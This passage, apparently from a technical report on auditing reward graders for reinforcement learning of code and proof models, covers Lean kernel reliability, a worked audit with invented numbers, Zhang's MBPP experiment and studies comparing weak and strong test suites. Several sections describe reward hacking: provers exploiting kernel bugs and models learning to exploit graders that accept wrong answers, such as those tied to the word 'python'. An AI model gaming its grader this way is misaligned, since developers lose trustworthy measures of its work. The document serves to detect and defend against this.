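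The logic is probably the safest component. In an October 2026 discussion of Lean's reliability, Hales points to a 1997 paper by Benjamin Werner that shows how to translate standard set theory into the kind of type theory Lean uses. Werner also translated a version of that type theory back into set theory with extra axioms about very large sets, so a contradiction in that version would mean a contradiction in the extended set theory too. Hales says this gives mathematicians "some reassurance". De Moura describes the Collatz bug as a programming mistake, not a flaw in Lean's theory.

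Researchers disagree about how likely models are to exploit a bug. Ammanamanchi and colleagues warn that provers trained by reinforcement learning will find and exploit any loophole that increases their reward. Breitner (2026) calls the concern theoretical in *Riemann con leche*, having never seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without explicit instructions. But as with weak tests, a model can earn rewards from a bug it first triggered by accident.

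A secure check also takes fairly little work to set up, because one procedure works for every proof, whereas each new statement needs its own review. When an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November 2026, mathematicians could check it with con-leche, which Breitner had just finished. An auditor should keep the source of every accepted proof and a record of the kernel versions used, and recheck the proofs whenever someone reports a new kernel bug.

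## Auditing a grader with the finished reference

Once the reference has passed its own checks, an auditor can use it to measure the grader. The audit has five steps:

1. Collect outputs from the model that the grader will score, and draw one random sample from those it accepted and another from those it rejected.
2. Run the reference on both samples.
3. Adjudicate the cases where the grader and the reference disagree.
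4. Compute precision, recall and the false positive rate.
5. Repeat the audit during training, because the model's outputs change.

Many audits in earlier sections sampled only accepted work. That is enough to estimate precision, but recall and the false positive rate also depend on how much of the rejected work is correct.

### An invented example

Suppose a model writes 2,000 programs, and the grader accepts 1,200 and rejects 800. The auditor draws 300 of the accepted programs and 200 of the rejected ones.

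The reference rejects 60 of the 300 accepted programs. Adjudication shows that 33 of the 60 are wrong and that the reference wrongly rejected the other 27, for example because a test used an illegal input. The grader's precision is therefore 267/300, or 89%, rather than the 240/300, or 80%, calculated from the reference's results alone. In the other sample, the reference accepts 8 of the 200 programs, and adjudication confirms that all 8 are correct.

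Each sample is a quarter of its group, so the auditor multiplies the counts by four:

| | Correct | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader accepts | 1,068 | 132 | 1,200 |
| Grader rejects | 32 | 768 | 800 |
| Total | 1,100 | 900 | 2,000 |

Recall is 1,068/1,100, or 97.1%, and the false positive rate is 132/900, or 14.7%. Without adjudication, the false positive rate would have been 240/1,008, or 23.8%. If the auditor had sampled only 100 of the 800 rejected programs, each sampled program would have counted eight times instead of four.

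These figures are estimates from samples. For a proportion p in a sample of n programs, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The standard error for the precision of 89% is 1.8 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval extends about 3.5 points either way. Similar calculations give intervals of about 94% to 98.5% for recall and 11% to 19% for the false positive rate. The estimate of 32 wrongly rejected programs is based on only 8 in the sample, and the true number could plausibly be from 16 to 62.

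The formula assumes that every program is independent evidence. Programs for the same task often share a mistake or fail the same faulty test, which makes the real uncertainty larger. In his audit of MBPP, Zhang found that 47.57% of 2,821 programs that the original tests had accepted and MBPP+ had rejected were really wrong. Treating the programs as independent would give a margin of error of about 2 points. Zhang allowed for clustering by task and got an interval from 36.4% to 60.5%. An auditor should therefore sample a few programs from each of many tasks.

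### Errors that both checks share

Adjudicating only the disagreements misses errors that both checks share. In the example, both checks accepted 240 of the sampled programs. If 12 of these are wrong, the true precision is 255/300, or 85%, but the audit would not reveal it. Both checks can accept a wrong program if neither test suite includes an input that triggers the fault, or if the people who wrote the suites misread the task in the same way.

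Medical researchers face the same problem when they evaluate a diagnostic test against an imperfect standard. Retesting only the patients whose results conflict is called "discrepancy analysis". *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a systematic review, reports that this practice is typically not recommended because it produces biased estimates. In a grader audit, the bias makes precision look too high, because adjudication can turn an apparent false positive into a correct acceptance but never examines the programs that the grader and the reference both accepted.

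The auditor can reduce the bias by also adjudicating a random sample of the agreements. Mixing these with the disagreements keeps the adjudicators from knowing the verdicts in advance. But even if the auditor examines 60 of the 240 programs and finds no errors, up to about 5% of the 240, or 12 programs, could still be wrong.

### Who should adjudicate?

Adjudicators make mistakes too. Before auditing all 2,821 programs, Zhang tried to validate the labels on small samples. In one check of 20 programs labelled as wrong, closer inspection overturned 6 labels. Zhang then wrote explicit rules for excusing a program and applied them to every case.

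Language models can help with this work if the programs come from a much weaker model. Zhang had models read programs without running them and measured how often they rated a random correct program above a random wrong one. Guessing would give 50%. On programs from small models, GPT-5.6 scored about 96% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro about 89%.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored only 62% on programs it had written, and MiMo-v2.5-Pro scored 64% on its own. Each did about as badly on the other's programs, so the main difficulty seems to be that stronger models make mistakes that are harder to spot. Developers who audit a leading model therefore can't rely on a similar model's judgments and need executable evidence or human experts.

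### Repeating the audit during training

A grader's low error rate before training doesn't guarantee that training will go well. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) describes experiments with graders that also accepted wrong answers close to the right number. One accepted them on both sides of the right number, and another on only one side. The second grader accepted fewer wrong answers at first, but training with it gave worse results, probably because the model learned to consistently overestimate or underestimate. The false positive rate rose to nearly 100% with both graders.

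Gupta and Joshi describe a more extreme case from the same work. The model's accuracy was 0.6% after training with a grader that accepted wrong answers associated with the word "python", compared with 85.6% after training with a correct grader. When a different trigger worked only half the time, the model did not learn to exploit it.

Gupta and Joshi therefore recommend measuring both error rates on the model's own outputs at the start and end of training, and reporting a reward from a trusted check alongside the training reward. If the training reward keeps rising while the trusted one stalls or falls, the model is probably exploiting the grader. A developer can make these measurements on saved outputs without interrupting the run. In the SWE-Gym experiment described earlier, Zhang and colleagues regraded patches from models that had never trained on the added tests. The added tests rejected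 about 19% of the passing patches on the affected tasks throughout training, so the problem did not grow.

Using the trusted check as the reward only occasionally may not prevent exploitation. In experiments Gupta and Joshi describe, using it every 10 steps let stalled models resume learning, but preventing a collapse required using it every 2 steps, and few gold references are fast enough for that.

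*Rate or Fate?* (2026) recommends estimating J early in training, since more training can't compensate for a grader whose J is zero or negative. For the invented example, J is 1 − 0.147 − 0.029, or about 0.82, which is reassuring only if the errors are random.

### Zhang's experiment with MBPP

In July 2026, Zhang published an experiment on how a weak test suite affects training. One group of models trained with MBPP's original tests as the reward, and the other with only the extra tests from MBPP+. Everything else was the same, including the 250 training tasks and the training method, GRPO. Zhang ran each version five times with Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, at 400 steps per run, then repeated the experiment with deepseek-coder-1.3b and Llama-3.2-1B.

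Zhang preregistered the main comparison, fixing the analysis before seeing the results. The question was whether the weak tests would lower scores on 292 new tasks by at least 1.5 percentage points.

Before training, Zhang also ran an audit that took little compute. The untrained model wrote 16 programs for each task, and Zhang calculated what share of the programs that passed the original tests failed MBPP+. This share predicted well on which tasks training would later reward programs that fail MBPP+. The rank correlation was 0.80, and 0.81 and 0.70 for the other two models, where 1 means the two measures put the tasks in exactly the same order. On tasks the audit had flagged, 45.9% of the rewarded programs failed MBPP+, compared with 2.1% on the others.

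The audit can help a developer decide which suites to repair first. About half of the rewarded programs that MBPP+ rejected came from 18 of the 250 tasks. But a high score may mean that the MBPP+ tests are faulty. The verdicts before and during training come from the same two suites, so a task whose extra tests reject correct programs will look suspicious both times.

The audit can also miss disagreements. If the model solves a task only once in 16 attempts, the audit has only one passing program to check. Programs written during training later revealed disagreements on 74 tasks where the audit had found none.

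The weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points compared with MBPP+. But on the new tasks, the models trained with MBPP+ scored only 0.20 points higher (90% confidence interval −0.42 to 0.74), so the preregistered analysis ruled out a loss of 1.5 points from training with the weak tests. The other two models also met this standard overall, although Llama's results on the MBPP tasks alone were too uncertain to meet it.

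The effect may be small partly because training did not teach the models new mistakes. The untrained models already wrote most of the characteristic wrong programs. GRPO also doesn't favour wrong programs over correct ones when both pass. However, in 12–14% of the groups with at least one passing program, GRPO rewarded only programs that MBPP+ rejected. The share of such groups did not grow during training. It also did not grow in 800-step runs with the two smaller models, though a moderate increase could have gone undetected in the Llama runs.

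### How far does the result carry?

The experiment is unusually careful, but it was unlikely to find a large effect because training improved the first model's scores by only 2.3–2.9 points on new MBPP tasks and 1.6–1.7 points on HumanEval+. A loss of 1.5 points would have erased more than half of the gain, so a smaller loss could still be meaningful even if one of 1.5 points is ruled out.

The stronger suite was also far from perfect, since about half of the rewarded programs it rejected were not confirmed as wrong. Training with MBPP+ therefore removed many false positives but added false negatives. The experiment doesn't show what a nearly error-free suite would have achieved.

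The new tasks were also graded with MBPP+ tests, which should have slightly favoured the models trained with them, so the tiny difference is more convincing. But this result applies to small models and short functions, and a larger model on longer tasks has more ways to pass a weak test.

### Studies in which better tests helped

Several other studies did find better results with stronger tests. The table gives differences in percentage points on benchmark tasks.

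| Study | Model | Training tasks | Gain from stronger tests | Runs per suite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang | Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 250 short functions | 0.2 | 5 |
| *Klear-CodeTest* (2025) | Qwen3-4B | 3,000 contest problems | 1.8 | Not stated |
| Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping* | Qwen3-32B | About 3,300 contest problems | 2.4 | Not stated |
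| Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic-SWE* | Qwen3.5-4B | 4,889 repository tasks | At least 3.6 | 1 |
| Zhang and colleagues, SWE-Gym | Qwen3.5-9B | 512 repository tasks | −0.1 and 1.1 (two benchmarks) | 3 |

The earlier results for HardTests, CodeContests+ and CodeHacker also favoured stronger tests, mostly by a few points.

In *Klear-CodeTest*, the gain came almost entirely from medium and hard problems. The model already solved over 98% of the easy ones with either set of tests. The two versions also ran programs in different sandboxes and may have used different problems, so the tests may not explain the whole difference.

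Yiwen Zhang, Xiaodong Yan and their co-workers had a language model write nearly correct programs and then tests to break them. They kept tests that rejected different combinations of these programs. The 2.4 points in the table exclude a further gain from a reward that gave partial credit. They also trained the same model with four other sets of tests, and it scored between 65.3% and 66.2% with each. It scored slightly higher with tests that a language model had written directly than with those from HardTests or CodeContests+, so a suite that performs better as a grader does not always train a better model.

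Liu and colleagues provide the strongest evidence against generalizing from MBPP. A language-model agent wrote plausible wrong patches for 17,861 repository tasks and ran each task's tests on them. For 5,351 tasks, a wrong patch earned the full reward. In one task, inverting a black-and-white image with Pillow, an image library, caused an error. The original test called the inversion function but never checked the result, so a patch that returned the image unchanged passed.

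The agent strengthened most of these suites, and the researchers trained two models on the same 4,889 tasks, one with the original tests and one with the new tests. The model trained with the new tests solved 59.1% of the problems in a subset of SWE-bench Verified after 200 steps, while the other never exceeded 55.5% in 350 steps.

### Why the results differ

The studies differ in how many tasks had weak tests. Arctic-SWE used only tasks whose test suites had accepted a wrong patch. The audit in the MBPP experiment flagged 77 of 250 training tasks, and the added tests in SWE-Gym covered only about a quarter of the tasks. A small average effect is less surprising when most rewards stay the same.

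The training method may matter too. In Arctic-SWE, a task left the training set for good once all eight attempts at it had passed, so weak tests can remove a task before the model has learned to solve it. By step 250, training with the original tests had dropped 40.9% of the tasks, compared with 29.0% with the stronger tests. The MBPP models were trained without such a rule, so false passes could not permanently remove tasks from their training.

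The Arctic-SWE model also had more to learn: it improved by more than 11 points in 200 steps, compared with less than 3 points for Zhang's first model. In the contest studies, better tests often corrected false negatives as well as false positives.

Chance may explain some of the gains. In the SWE-Gym experiment, repeated runs on the same tasks had standard deviations of 1.0 to 3.7 points, about as large as the differences in the table. The Arctic-SWE model with stronger tests led at every checkpoint compared, but the checkpoints all came from one run. Most of the positive results also come from teams testing their own suites. The repeated gains make some benefit likely, especially when many tests are very weak, but its size is uncertain. Even without a training gain, a developer can justify better tests for accurate measurement, since weak tests exaggerated the MBPP models' progress.

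### Choosing a reference for each grader

A reference may require mostly computing time or mostly human work. Wang and colleagues ran programs more than 300 million times on a cluster with 25,000 processor cores to check the CodeContests+ suites against past contest submissions. Repository tasks need fewer runs, but they need more human judgment because their descriptions are less specific.

| Grader | Suitable reference | Main cost | Main blind spot |
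|---|---|---|---|
| A few tests for a function | A large suite in the style of EvalPlus, with brute force to check expected outputs; a proof if the specification is precise | Computing: roughly 100 to 800 tests per program | Mistakes in the reference solution and conventions the task never states |
| Contest tests | Validated generators, a checker for multiple answers, and several independent solutions | Computing, especially for large inputs | Misreadings that the solutions share, and slow programs that the inputs don't expose |
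| Repository tests | Extra tests based on wrong patches, alternative correct fixes, and human adjudication | At least $1.30 per task in model use for SWE-Gym; about two hours of engineers' time per flagged task for SWE-Bench Pro | Requirements the issue leaves open, and faults that no test triggers |
| Final-answer matcher | A Lean proof that the answer equals the key, or that it solves the problem; people for undecided cases | Repeated proof attempts and checks of each translation | Errors in the key or the translation, and hard problems left undecided |
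| Model judge for written proofs | Step-by-step checks in Lean, with experts reviewing translations and rejected steps | Expert time | Steps that Lean proved by a different argument, and mistakes that the translation corrected |
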